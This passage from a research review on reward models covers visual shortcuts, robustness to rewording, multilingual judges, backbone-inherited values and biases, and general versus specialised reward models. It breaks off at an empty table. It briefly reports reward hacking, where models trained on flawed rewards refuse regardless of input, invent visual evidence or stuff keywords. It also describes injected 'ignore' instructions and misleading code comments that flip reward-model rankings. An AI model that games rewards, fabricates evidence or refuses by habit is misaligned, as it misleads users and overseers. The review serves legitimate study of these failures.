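VLFeedback, POVID and RLHF-V differ in many ways besides their shortcuts. *Same Reward, Different Skills* describes a more controlled experiment, though on a model that answers questions rather than a reward model. One version of the training used reinforcement learning on 2,880 prompts with images. Another version used the same images, starting model and reward, but each prompt also included a caption that contained the answer.

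The version with captions still earned nearly all of the reward for accuracy. But when tested on images alone, its score on the main measure of visual skill rose by only 0.12, compared with 0.32 for the version without captions. The gap appeared in every training run. The captions made the reward easier to earn, so the model learned less from the images, even though they were always present.

Models of this kind can depend heavily on images when a task requires it. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) used four-option questions to test models that take text, images and sound. The models scored 9 to 23 points above chance with text alone and roughly 45 to 55 points above chance with all three. The tasks and models differ from those of Li, Wen and colleagues, but the contrast suggests that the small loss from removing images from preference pairs is due more to the pairs than to an inability to use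 images.

The frozen-backbone experiments are also evidence that the data matters. Li, Fan and colleagues got better results from edited captions than from the same number of labelled preference pairs. But the captions were 2.4 times as long as the labelled responses, so the amount of text could explain some of the difference.

Rewarding a model directly for using the right input can be difficult. *Seeing What Should Be Heard* (2026) considered a reward that a model processing images and sound would earn only if swapping the relevant input changed its answer and swapping the other input did not. The researchers dropped it before training because every response would have earned zero. Once the model had written its response, its answer depended far more on that text than on the image or sound. A judge that reasons before giving a verdict could have the same problem, because a mistaken description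 early in its reasoning may outweigh the picture.

A reward model's weak visual checks also affect the model trained on its scores. According to *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training on imperfect rewards can lead a model to refuse questions whatever the image contains, invent visual evidence, or fill its answers with keywords.

*VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tests vision-language models on damaged images and finds that weaknesses vary between model families. Developers build reward models on this kind of model, but the results don't carry over directly, because a reward model that relies on text may give almost the same scores when the picture is damaged. A corruption test is therefore informative only if it uses preference pairs that a text-only model can't rank correctly.

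### Small changes to wording

Text-only reward models also have shortcuts. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues built reWordBench by applying 28 transformations to English pairs from RewardBench, none of which should change which response ranks first. Some transformations use fixed templates, such as adding quotation marks. Others imitate everyday noise, such as paraphrases, typing errors and faulty speech recognition. A third group targets code, mathematics or safety.

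They tested ten leading reward models from late 2024, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy before and after seven of the transformations for two Skywork models, an 8-billion-parameter scalar model and a 70-billion-parameter judge. The starting accuracy varies because each transformation applies to different pairs.

| Change | Scalar model, 8B | Judge, 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Ten quotation marks on each side of the prompt and responses | 91% → 92% | 95% → 95% |
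| One letter missing from 30% of words | 91% → 88% | 92% → 90% |
| Paraphrase | 91% → 75% | 92% → 82% |
| Letters replaced by identical-looking characters | 90% → 59% | 92% → 59% |
| Better response quoted before the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | 91% → 82% | 95% → 81% |
| Comment "bad" after every line of both programs | 93% → 93% | 99% → 99% |
| Comment "bad" in the correct program, "good" in the wrong one | 93% → 22% | 99% → 42% |

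Adding the comment "bad" to both programs made no difference, but adding opposite comments reversed most of the rankings. Both models therefore treated the comments as evidence of quality, even though the comments do not change what either program does.

Some of these failures may come from the backbone rather than the preference data. Comments like these are probably rare in preference pairs, so the models may have learned to rely on comments when their backbones were trained on code. Replacing a Latin "e" with the identical-looking Cyrillic letter changes the tokens that the backbone receives, so that failure may start in the backbone too. To attribute a failure to preference data, researchers would need to change the data and see whether the failure goes away.

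Wu and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind by training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. They used a dataset in which people had rated each response, and a Llama model with 70 billion parameters wrote the paraphrases. For a response y with human rating s and paraphrase y′, the loss is

loss = (r(y) − s)² + α(r(y) − r(y′))².

They set α to 10, so a one-point gap between the two versions is penalised ten times as heavily as a one-point error against the human rating. The table compares this regularised model with a standard one. "Changed" means the average over all applicable transformations.

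| Category | Standard, original | Standard, changed | Drop | Regularised, original | Regularised, changed | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 15.3 | 90.5% | 82.6% | 7.9 |
| Harder chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 16.6 | 66.4% | 57.7% | 8.7 |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 9.2 | 78.9% | 73.1% | 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 20.7 | 84.9% | 69.1% | 15.8 |

On harder chat, regularisation roughly halved the drop in accuracy from the original to the changed pairs. Accuracy on the changed pairs rose by 3.6 points, but more than half of the reduction came from a 4.2-point fall in accuracy on the original pairs. On safety, the drop shrank even though the regularised model was less accurate on both versions. Wu and colleagues suggest that safety did not benefit because the training data had no explicit safety examples.

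The method helped most with changes the model had not been trained on. On harder chat, the drop from paraphrases only fell from 6.6 to 6.4 points, while the drop from all other transformations fell from 17.1 to 8.9. The penalty seems to have made the model rely less on surface features in general. Adding the paraphrases as extra training examples with the same ratings helped less, leaving a drop of 12.9 points on harder chat.

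A penalty on score differences encourages invariance but not sensitivity. A reward model that gave every response the same score would incur no penalty, and only the human ratings prevent this. Heavy regularisation could therefore make a model less sensitive to small changes that matter, which may partly explain why accuracy fell on the original pairs.

The regularised model still led to better answers. When each reward model picked the best of 64 responses or responses to train on, a judge preferred the regularised model's results in up to 59% of comparisons. The judge was the same Llama model that wrote the paraphrases, so its preferences could have influenced both the training and the evaluation.

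### Preference data in 72 languages

If preference data decide how a reward model behaves, multilingual data should improve its judgments outside English. Anugraha, Hung and colleagues tested this with mR3, a family of judges built on Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They trained the judges on 100,000 examples in 72 languages to reproduce explanations and verdicts from GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model. But about 95% of the examples come from 26 languages with plenty of text, and the 21 languages with the least text contribute 33 examples in total.

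The main comparison is with R3, an earlier family of judges that used the same backbones but only English examples. MM-Eval covers 18 languages, and IndoPref contains human-labeled Indonesian pairs. The last column is the plain average of the four benchmarks.

| Model | Training examples | M-RewardBench | RewardBench (English) | MM-Eval | IndoPref | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | None | 84.5% | 88.0% | 80.1% | 68.8% | 80.4% |
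| R3 4B | 14,000 English | 84.6% | 87.5% | 79.4% | 70.8% | 80.6% |
| mR3 4B, small set | 10,000 multilingual | 86.1% | 88.5% | 79.3% | 70.0% | 80.9% |
| mR3 4B | 100,000 multilingual | 87.6% | 89.7% | 82.6% | 72.2% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | None | 88.5% | 89.7% | 84.3% | 73.2% | 83.9% |
| R3 14B | 4,000 English | 88.1% | 91.0% | 84.0% | 72.7% | 83.9% |
| mR3 14B | 100,000 multilingual | 89.2% | 90.8% | 86.1% | 74.1% | 85.0% |
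| Nemotron-Multilingual 49B | 40,500 multilingual | 89.0% | 89.6% | 76.3% | 68.4% | 80.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | None | 89.1% | 90.3% | 85.0% | 72.2% | 84.1% |

At 4 billion parameters, mR3 beat R3 by 2.5 points on average, but it was trained on seven times as many examples. When trained on a similar number, it led by 0.4 points, and R3 was slightly ahead on MM-Eval and IndoPref. The full mR3 model also beat R3 by 2.2 points in English, so much of its advantage is not specific to other languages. An English-only judge trained on 100,000 examples would be a fairer comparison.

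The quality of the examples mattered at least as much. Training on examples in many languages raised the 4-billion-parameter judge's average over seven benchmarks from 79.6% to 82.1% when the usual teacher wrote the explanations, but lowered it to 78.2% when a weaker model wrote them.

Anugraha and colleagues emphasise that the 14-billion-parameter judge beat much larger models. It averaged 4.2 points more than Nemotron-Multilingual, but untrained Qwen3 was already 3.1 points ahead, so most of that lead came from the backbone. The judge led GPT-OSS-120B by 0.9 points on average and by 0.1 on M-RewardBench. GPT-OSS-120B led by 0.7 to 1.1 points on three other benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics and safety.

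A more accurate reward model did not always produce a better system after training, either. The team used mR3 14B and Nemotron-Multilingual to choose training pairs for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. On chat in 23 languages, the model trained on Nemotron's pairs won 47.0% of comparisons against GPT-4.1 mini, and the one trained on mR3's pairs won 45.2%. The mR3 version did better on knowledge and on all three mathematics tests.

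### What a fixed backbone leaves open

Supporters of the pretraining explanation can accept nearly all of these results. Li, Wen and colleagues used one family of vision-language models, and Wu and colleagues trained their regularised model from a single starting point. Such experiments can show that data and training method matter, but not that pretraining doesn't. The reweighting result also depends on the backbone, because giving more weight to pairs that need the image helps only if the model can learn to interpret the image.

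Li and colleagues also found that out-of-distribution accuracy generally rose when the model could divide each image into more parts, which gave it more visual detail. The exception was the VLFeedback model, which already transferred fairly well. Going from six parts to twelve reduced SFD only a little more, so more visual detail alone did not remove the shortcuts.

The mR3 study includes a rare comparison of different backbones trained on the same examples. The table shows accuracy before and after training for three 14-billion-parameter backbones.

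| Backbone | M-RewardBench | MM-Eval | IndoPref |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 68.5% → 87.1% | 58.8% → 81.9% | 55.2% → 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 77.2% → 85.4% | 78.0% → 81.5% | 70.0% → 68.1% |
| Qwen3 14B | 88.5% → 89.2% | 84.3% → 86.1% | 73.2% → 74.1% |

Judge training narrowed the range across the three backbones on M-RewardBench from 20 points to 4, which supports the case that data matters. But even without judge training, Qwen3 beat the other two backbones after theirs on all three benchmarks. Some of DeepSeek's gain may also come from learning the required format, since before training it scored 21.8% on a four-option knowledge test, below the 25% expected from guessing. The backbones also differ in the training they received after pretraining, so the comparison shows the effect of the whole starting model rather than pretraining alone.

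English-only preference data can also produce strong multilingual results. The newer Skywork scalar model, trained on such data, averaged 88.2% on M-RewardBench, while the mR3 judge with the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 backbone averaged 88.4%. The two models differ in type and in the amount of training data, but their scores suggest that a good multilingual backbone needs few preferences in other languages to do well on translated pairs.

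Training can still determine whether a model can use what its backbone has learned. Before mR3 training, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 66.8% on a test of mathematics answers in Swahili when it reasoned in English, and 8.0% when it had to reason in Swahili. A score that low suggests it often failed to give a usable verdict. After mR3 training, it scored 70.2% when reasoning in English and 68.2% in Swahili.

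## The case that the backbone passes on its own preferences

In the mR3 experiments, judges trained on the same examples but with different backbones differed in accuracy. Other experiments confirm that a reward model gets part of its skill from its backbone. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) reports that choosing a better backbone improved performance by up to 14% over the most common choice. For *RewardBench 2* (2025), researchers trained reward models on the same mix of preferences, starting from several versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Every version with further training after pretraining made a better reward model than the plain pretrained one.

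The inheritance explanation adds that a reward model gets preferences as well as skill from its backbone. Suppose a user asks whether to take a better job abroad or stay near family. A good answer could stress either independence or closeness to family. Two equally broad and capable backbones might produce reward models that favour different answers. In that case, the choice of backbone could matter more than how broadly it was pretrained.

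### Scoring every one-word answer

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, looked for such preferences by asking, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as a separate answer, then ranked the tokens by score. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma. This exhaustive search finds the highest- and lowest-scoring single-token answers without relying on examples chosen by researchers.

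The search covered ten leading open reward models. Two came from the same developer, who used the same preference data for both. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "love". The Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest, at 3.36, and "love" at 2.28.

The backbone alone explained about 27% of the variation in how similarly the ten models ranked tokens. But its effect was no longer statistically significant at the usual level once the team controlled for developer, size and position on the RewardBench leaderboard. Leaderboard position is a poor control because it overlaps with the backbone. Three Gemma models ranked second, third and fifth, all six Llama models ranked between tenth and twentieth, and the remaining Gemma model ranked 31st.

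In 2026, Christian and colleagues ran a more targeted test on the same ten models. They used 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. To save computation, they scored words from two psychological dictionaries instead of the whole vocabulary. One dictionary lists words for agency, meaning individual goals and achievement ("success", "skills"), and for communion, meaning relationships with others ("love", "friends").

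On questions about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On questions about the worst thing, both differences reversed. The effect sizes were 0.40 to 0.43, measured by Cohen's d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. If both groups follow bell curves, a d of 0.4 means that a random value from the higher group exceeds one from the lower group about 61% of the time, compared with 50% with no difference.

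The two groups therefore overlap a lot. In the full-vocabulary search, the 10 top-scoring tokens for Gemma-based models included an average of 5 communion words and no agency words. For Llama-based models, the averages were 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

The reversal on negative questions matters because a reward model could also favour a word regardless of the question. A general bias towards agency words would have raised them on both positive and negative questions. The 2025 study found a similar bias in many of the models, which gave higher scores to more common words even after the team controlled for how positive the words were. The second dictionary, which covers moral values, gave less consistent results. Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher on both kinds of question, which looks more like a bias towards the words than a preference for the value.

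This comparison can't show that the backbone caused the difference. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while no Llama-based one has more than 8 billion. The ten models also come from several developers, who used different data and training methods.

### The difference between two models as a reward

If the difference comes from the backbones, it should be present before anyone trains a reward model. Christian and colleagues checked how likely Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B were to produce each agency and communion word as an answer. Llama ranked agency words higher and Gemma ranked communion words higher, and the pattern again reversed on negative questions. These results appeared in both the pretrained models and the versions trained to follow instructions.

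They then turned the difference between the two language models into a reward model. The method comes from the mathematics of RLHF, in which training raises the reward while a penalty keeps the system close to its starting point. If π₁(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gives to answer y for prompt x, the best possible trained model gives it the probability

π₂(y|x) = π₁(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

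Here r is the reward, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π₂(y|x) / π₁(y|x)] + c(x).

The term c(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it doesn't affect their ranking. Implicit reward models trained with DPO rely on the same relationship, but it also holds for two models trained separately, as long as both give every answer a nonzero probability. Researchers can therefore ask what reward would turn Gemma into Llama.

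In practice, the raw formula gives too much importance to answers that neither model would produce. Suppose Gemma gives "Freedom" a probability of 5% and Llama gives it 50%. The log ratio is 2.3. A meaningless token with a probability of one in a trillion under Gemma and one in a billion under Llama has a log ratio of 6.9, so it would rank above "Freedom". Christian and colleagues correct this by multiplying the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities. With p for Gemma's probability and q for Llama's,

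score = ½(p + q)(log q − log p).

"Freedom" now scores 0.63 and the meaningless token scores almost zero. To check that the measure detects real changes in values, the team fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "duty" and "obedience". When they compared the copy with the original, those ten words had the highest scores.

In the comparison of Gemma 2 2B with Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" scored highest among the 85,517 shared tokens, and "Love" scored second-lowest, above only a formatting symbol. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma 2 model with a Llama 3 model, which covered models from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

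The gap between the two words generally grew with model size. The score depends on probabilities, so the gap could widen because a larger model is more certain of the answer that a smaller one already favoured, not necessarily because it holds stronger values. All 21 comparisons also used a single question.

### Same preference data, different backbones

The most direct evidence comes from reward models that Christian and colleagues trained themselves. They started from the instruction-trained versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and trained both with identical settings. They made two passes over the preference data, using the standard Bradley-Terry loss and low-rank adaptation, which trains small added matrices and leaves the backbone's original weights unchanged.

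They varied the source and amount of data. One source was Skywork's set of about 77,000 preference pairs. The other was Unified Feedback, a collection of about 850,000 pairs, from which they took subsets of 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000. They saved each model every 1,000 steps and repeated the full token search on the saved versions.

In the Skywork runs, the gap between the Llama and Gemma models was widest at the start of training. It narrowed over the first four saved versions, then levelled off about a third of the way through without closing. Both models had moved towards each other. The Gemma model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama model raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered its score for "accuracy".

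The amount of data affected the final gap, but its source made little difference. Christian and colleagues conclude that it takes roughly 100,000 pairs or more to mitigate the difference between Llama and Gemma. That figure depends on the backbones. In an exploratory run, the Qwen2.5 3B reward model favoured communion even more than the Gemma one did. Its gap with Llama did not narrow during the Skywork training and remained after 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback.

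A large gap also remained between Gemma- and Llama-based models that Yang and colleagues had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. Those models keep a text-generation loss to preserve the backbone's internal states. This method improved accuracy on new preference datasets, but it may also preserve the backbone's preferences. Nobody has tested this by training the same models with and without the extra loss and comparing their values.

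A backbone's preference can survive training on identical data, even though the reward head usually starts with random weights and has no preferences of its own. This follows from the same algebra that lets an English training pair change a Portuguese ranking. With a linear head and a fixed backbone, a training pair can change how "Freedom" scores relative to "Love" even if neither word appears in it. "Freedom" gains on "Love" whenever the backbone represents it as closer to what distinguishes the better response from the worse one. Two backbones can represent the words and responses differently, so the same pairs can raise "Freedom" relative to "Love" with one backbone and lower it with the other.

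This would also fit the levelling-off, because pairs the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little further effect. But it is only a possible mechanism, and Christian and colleagues leave open how the values pass from the backbone to the reward model.

### Backbones that converge

In an earlier study, *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) found that training on the same preferences largely overrode the backbones' differences. They added different opening sentences, such as "I am a woman." or "I am a man.", to the same response and recorded which version the reward model preferred. An unbiased model would choose each about half the time.

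The reward models used seven backbones, from OPT with 350 million parameters to Llama 2 with 13 billion. Much of the preference data came from Reddit, with the comment that had more upvotes treated as the better of two. On data from a legal-advice forum, the reward model built on Llama 2 7B scored a response higher with "I am a woman." added than without it in 98.8% of cases. Adding the sentence only to the worse response lowered accuracy by 18 points from 79%, so it sometimes outweighed the content.

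To find the source of this bias, Kumar and colleagues tested the backbones before reward training. They prompted each to choose between the two responses and compared its probabilities for the tokens "1" and "2". The backbones had different preferences. Flan-T5, for example, favoured "I am white." over "I am hispanic.", and Falcon did the opposite. After training on the Reddit data, the reward models they analysed shared a preference for "woman" over "man" and generally favoured "black" over the other racial descriptions.

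The direction of the bias also changed with the data. Reward models trained on preference data that Anthropic collected on machine-written responses favoured responses without a gender sentence over responses with one. This is strong evidence that the preference data determined the direction. The evidence for convergence is weaker, because the team measured the backbones by prompting them and the reward models by their trained scores. Some of the initial variety could come from backbones answering the prompt badly.

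Kumar and colleagues also reduced the bias by changing the training data. They made three copies of each training pair with randomly chosen identity sentences, which taught the model that the sentences did not predict the better response. This greatly reduced the effect on accuracy. Training with gender sentences also helped with racial ones, though less than training with racial sentences did.

### Whether the findings conflict

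Kumar and colleagues attribute bias mainly to the preference data, while Christian and colleagues trace it to pretraining, but their results differ less than their conclusions do. In both studies, backbones start with different leanings, and training on the same preferences usually brings them closer together.

The two papers differ partly in what they count as convergence. Kumar and colleagues emphasise that the reward models came to favour the same identities, though the strength of that preference still varied. For racial sentences on the legal-advice data, the average deviation from an even split was 33 points with Falcon and 48 with Flan-T5, out of a maximum of 50. Christian and colleagues focus on the gap that remains, so they would count a difference like this as a lasting effect of the backbone.

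A likely reason the identity preferences aligned more fully is that the training data contain more evidence about them. The amount of data can't explain the difference, since the Reddit sets had only around 10,000 examples each. But Reddit comments often include personal statements, and upvotes may favour some of them, while few preference pairs depend on whether freedom is better than love. If this explanation is right, preference data determine a reward model's preferences on the matters they cover, and the backbone determines much of the rest. Researchers could check this by counting how often each kind of content separates the better response from the worse one in the training pairs.

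The training methods may also matter. Low-rank adaptation limits how far a backbone can change, so full fine-tuning might have closed more of the gap between Llama and Gemma. A fair comparison would require running both tests on the same reward models.

### A stable bias

A reward model can pass every test of invariance and still have a preference inherited from its backbone. If the backbone represents "freedom" and its translations similarly, the process that carries a preference for accurate answers from English to Portuguese will also carry over a preference for freedom. The reward model would then score answers consistently in every language. Broader pretraining could make such a bias more uniform across languages without reducing it.

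Accuracy tests are also unlikely to reveal a preference inherited from the backbone, because they mostly use pairs with a clear winner. Averaging the scores of several reward models doesn't help if they share a backbone. The simplest check is to compare reward models with different backbones on questions that have several good answers, such as the one about a job abroad.

Training can greatly magnify a small difference in scores. Under the RLHF formula, if one answer scores m higher than another, the best possible trained model multiplies the odds of the first over the second by e^(m/β). With β at 0.05, a lead of 0.2 multiplies the odds by about 55. Real training falls short of this, and Christian and colleagues did not train any systems with their reward models, so it is unknown how much an inherited preference changes a chatbot's advice.

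### Evidence from other languages

Neither study tested prompts in other languages or used images. The one small hint about other languages comes from the comparison of Gemma with Llama, where the Chinese character for "love" was also among the fifteen tokens that leaned most towards Gemma. But the question was in English, and the character's score was close to zero.

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides broader evidence. Its benchmark, CARB, covers ten cultures, each in its own language. The reward model has to pick the best of four responses, so chance accuracy is 25%. The table compares scores on the Chinese and English parts for eight of the ten leading models.

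| Model | Type | Chinese | English | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Judge | 80.7% | 66.8% | +13.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Judge | 80.7% | 69.0% | +11.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | Judge | 81.4% | 71.5% | +9.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Judge | 76.4% | 69.5% | +6.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | Judge | 78.3% | 71.5% | +6.8 |
| GPT-4o | Judge | 73.6% | 70.2% | +3.4 |
| Skywork-Reward, Gemma 2 27B | Scalar | 74.9% | 75.9% | −1.0 |
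| INF-ORM, Llama 3.1 70B | Scalar | 71.9% | 77.5% | −5.6 |

The two parts contain different questions, so the difference between a single model's scores on them means little. Among the judges, those from Chinese developers had a larger advantage in Chinese than OpenAI's did, though Qwen2.5 and GPT-4.1 were almost level. This would be expected if models reflect their pretraining text, but it could also come from knowing more about Chinese culture, which is a skill rather than a preference. The scalar models can't show which explanation is right, because they differ from the judges in type and training as well as backbone.

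Zhang and colleagues also kept the prompt in one language and translated the response into others. They measured consistency as e^(−k|Δ|), where Δ is the change in score and k sets how quickly consistency falls. A Qwen-based Skywork model was fairly consistent with Chinese prompts, while a Llama-based and a Gemma-based model leaned towards English. Those last two models come from the same family, developed by Yang and colleagues, so the lean could come from their shared training method or data instead of their backbones. The measure penalises a shift that affects all responses equally, even though such a shift doesn't change their ranking.

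### Evidence from images

Researchers have found similar biases in reward models that score generated images. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo et al., 2026) tested them on sets of pictures that differed mainly in the race or gender of the person shown. CLIP, which had no preference training, generally ranked pictures of Black people last. HPS, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on human choices between images, generally ranked pictures of White people highest, so at least part of its bias could come from CLIP.

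The effects became more serious when the team adjusted images to raise their scores. After adjustment with HPS, a classifier labelled more than 80% of the images that originally showed Black people as showing White people. PickScore mainly raised the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual, by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. PickScore and HPS started from the same backbone but used different preference data, so the backbone can't explain why their effects differ.

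Other work on image reward models also suggests that bias comes from the preference data. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) examined gender and ethnicity biases in human preference datasets, then looked for them in reward models trained on those datasets. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) found that ImageReward was less biased towards attractive faces than other reward models. This may be because its annotators' instructions put the least emphasis on personal taste. None of these studies trained different image backbones on the same preferences, as Christian and colleagues did with text, so they can't show how much of an image reward model's bias is inherited from its backbone.

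## One general reward model or several specialised ones

A developer who needs to score chat, answers about photographs and generated pictures can train one reward model for all three or a separate one for each. Supporters of general models argue that the tasks require some of the same skills, so a model that learns to catch a false claim about a photograph should also get better at noticing when a generated picture omits something in the prompt. Supporters of specialised models argue that the tasks compete for the model's limited capacity, that the largest dataset can dominate a mixture, and that a model used only on text doesn't need to judge pictures.

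The algebra of transfer between languages also applies to tasks. Training on one task helps with another if the direction from worse to better responses is similar in both, and does harm if the directions are opposed. Suppose one dataset favours short answers and another favours long ones, but both favour accurate answers. The difference in preferred length makes the two directions less similar, while the shared preference for accuracy makes them more similar. The algebra doesn't determine which effect is larger for a given pair of tasks, so researchers have to measure it.

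### Text preferences and image preferences

In *BaseReward* (September 2025), Zhang and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each of eleven preference datasets, five with images and six with only text. They built each model on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, and tested it on three image benchmarks and two text benchmarks (RewardBench and RM-Bench). The table gives the published averages for seven of the datasets.

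| Training data | Pairs | Image average | VL-RewardBench | Its hallucination pairs | Multimodal RewardBench | Text average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Reward (images) | 200,000 | 74.0 | 75.6 | 78.4 | 61.7 | 71.2 |
| RLAIF-V (images) | 83,000 | 65.1 | 73.2 | 92.4 | 65.3 | 67.1 |
| MMPR (images) | 2,000,000 | 64.0 | 78.7 | 95.5 | 69.8 | 64.7 |
| UltraFeedback, all pairs (text) | 300,000 | 71.7 | 57.1 | – | 71.1 | 75.3 |
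| UltraFeedback, widest gaps (text) | 63,000 | 71.5 | 56.1 | 62.6 | 68.4 | 76.9 |
| Olmo-2 (text) | 378,000 | 69.8 | 59.8 | 57.6 | 71.4 | 75.2 |
| Tulu-3 (text) | 65,000 | 67.8 | 55.1 | 60.4 | 70.1 | 71.2 |

Training on text-only data gave a reported average image score of 71.7, close to the 74.0 for the best image dataset, R1-Reward. However, these averages do not match the individual scores. Averaging those scores by the method the team uses to compare backbones gives 76.0 for R1-Reward and 71.2 for the best text-only set, a mixture of smaller sources, so the gap is about 5 points instead of 2.

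The benefit of text data also depended on the benchmark. In the table, the text-only sets roughly matched or beat the image sets on Multimodal RewardBench, but trailed every image set by at least 13 points on VL-RewardBench. On VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs, the text-only sets scored near 60%, while RLAIF-V and MMPR passed 90%.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the strong results on Multimodal RewardBench to the safety and mathematics content of the text data. Training on Tulu-3 gave 94.7% on safety and bias, compared with 38.2% for R1-Reward. But "unclear" is always the better answer to the bias questions, so a model could pass them with a cautious habit learned from text. Text preferences seem to have transferred well to questions that a model can judge mostly from the wording, and much less to those that require checking the picture. The *MSRL* judge did gain 7 points on VL-RewardBench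 from text training, but its developers then trained it on images.

On the text benchmarks, the best text-only dataset beat the best image dataset by 5.7 points. But one image dataset, R1-Reward, tied with the text dataset Tulu-3 and beat two other text datasets, so the team overstates the result when it says that virtually any text data did better here than image data.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether image preference data helps a reward model judge text. They trained one reward model on the seven most useful datasets and another on only the four text datasets among them. Adding the three image datasets did not improve results on either text benchmark. They also trained two language models without vision, from the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families, on the same text data. Both beat the vision-language model on text.

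The Qwen3 model is a generation newer than Qwen2.5-VL, which could explain its lead. Comparing Qwen2.5-VL with the Qwen2.5 model, which is from the same generation, avoids that problem, but this is only one comparison within one family. InternVL3 8B, a vision-language model from another family, averaged 81.1 on text after training on all seven datasets, compared with 74.8 for Qwen2.5-VL. Weak judgment of text may therefore be a problem with the Qwen2.5-VL backbone rather than with vision-language models in general.

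### Different backbones for different inputs

Zhang and colleagues compared eight vision-language backbones. Two of the image scores come from the MM-RLHF-RewardBench benchmark. One is pairwise accuracy, and the stricter one requires a model to rank every pair in a sample correctly.

| Backbone | Text average | Image average | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF, pairs | MM-RLHF, strict |
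|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2 8B | 76.3 | 70.3 | 69.8 | 68.1 | 81.0 | 62.2 |
| InternVL3 1B | 65.0 | 62.9 | 67.0 | 52.7 | 77.8 | 54.1 |
| InternVL3 2B | 70.7 | 71.3 | 73.8 | 66.4 | 83.0 | 62.2 |
| InternVL3 8B | 76.8 | 72.1 | 74.8 | 67.7 | 83.7 | 62.2 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 61.4 | 78.7 | 78.0 | 68.6 | 90.0 | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 60.8 | 77.9 | 71.1 | 66.2 | 91.8 | 82.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 63.0 | 80.2 | 79.8 | 67.1 | 93.5 | 80.4 |
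| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 69.1 | 81.1 | 82.8 | 70.5 | 92.9 | 78.3 |

The Qwen models did better on images and the InternVL models did better on text. This is weaker support for specialisation than it looks, because much of Qwen's lead on images comes from MM-RLHF-RewardBench, which makes up half of the average. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) lists that benchmark as having only 170 pairs. On the other two image benchmarks, Qwen2.5-VL 7B led InternVL3 8B by an average of 2.2 points, and InternVL was slightly ahead on one.

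The difference on text is more consistent. InternVL2 and InternVL3 scored within a point of each other at 8 billion parameters, and Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL scored within two points of each other at 7 billion. The gap is therefore between model families rather than generations. The comparison does not report which language model each backbone contains, so the gap could come from the language model, the image training or the instruction training that followed.

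Scores for the same backbone also vary without explanation. Qwen2.5-VL 7B averaged 63.0 on text in this comparison but 71.2 in the comparison of datasets, where the team trained it on R1-Reward. R1-Reward is the study's default training data, so these should be nearly the same model. The 8-point difference is larger than many of the effects the study reports.

The team also combined reward models. The image average below leaves out the strict score, so it is not comparable with the previous table.

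| Reward model, trained on the seven datasets | Image average | Text average |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 81.0 | 74.8 |
| InternVL3 8B | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Both, weighted by accuracy on held-out pairs | 81.2 | 77.6 |
| Both, weighted by average margin | 80.4 | 77.7 |
| Both, plain average of scores | 82.6 | 80.7 |
| Both, plus a Qwen3 8B language model trained only on text | 82.6 | 82.7 |

Averaging the two vision-language models' scores raised the image average by 1.6 points over the better model. On text, the pair did slightly worse than InternVL3 alone, and did better only with a text specialist added. A plain average also implicitly gives more weight to a model whose scores are more spread out.

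Zhang and colleagues advise developers to train separate text and multimodal reward models and to choose between them according to the input. They nonetheless trained their own multimodal model, BaseReward, on all seven datasets, a total of 2.8 million pairs, most with images but many with only text. Even so, BaseReward scored 50.3% on coding pairs with images, which is about chance, and the team attributes this to a lack of coding preferences.

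### Joint training on several visual tasks

In *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation*, Wang, Zang and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case for a general model. Their reward model, UnifiedReward, evaluates answers about images and videos, as well as generated images and videos. They trained it on about 236,000 examples from existing datasets, starting from the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-OneVision. They also trained a separate reward model on each of the four kinds of data and tested each one on all four.

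| Training data | Answers about images | Answers about videos | Generated images | Generated videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
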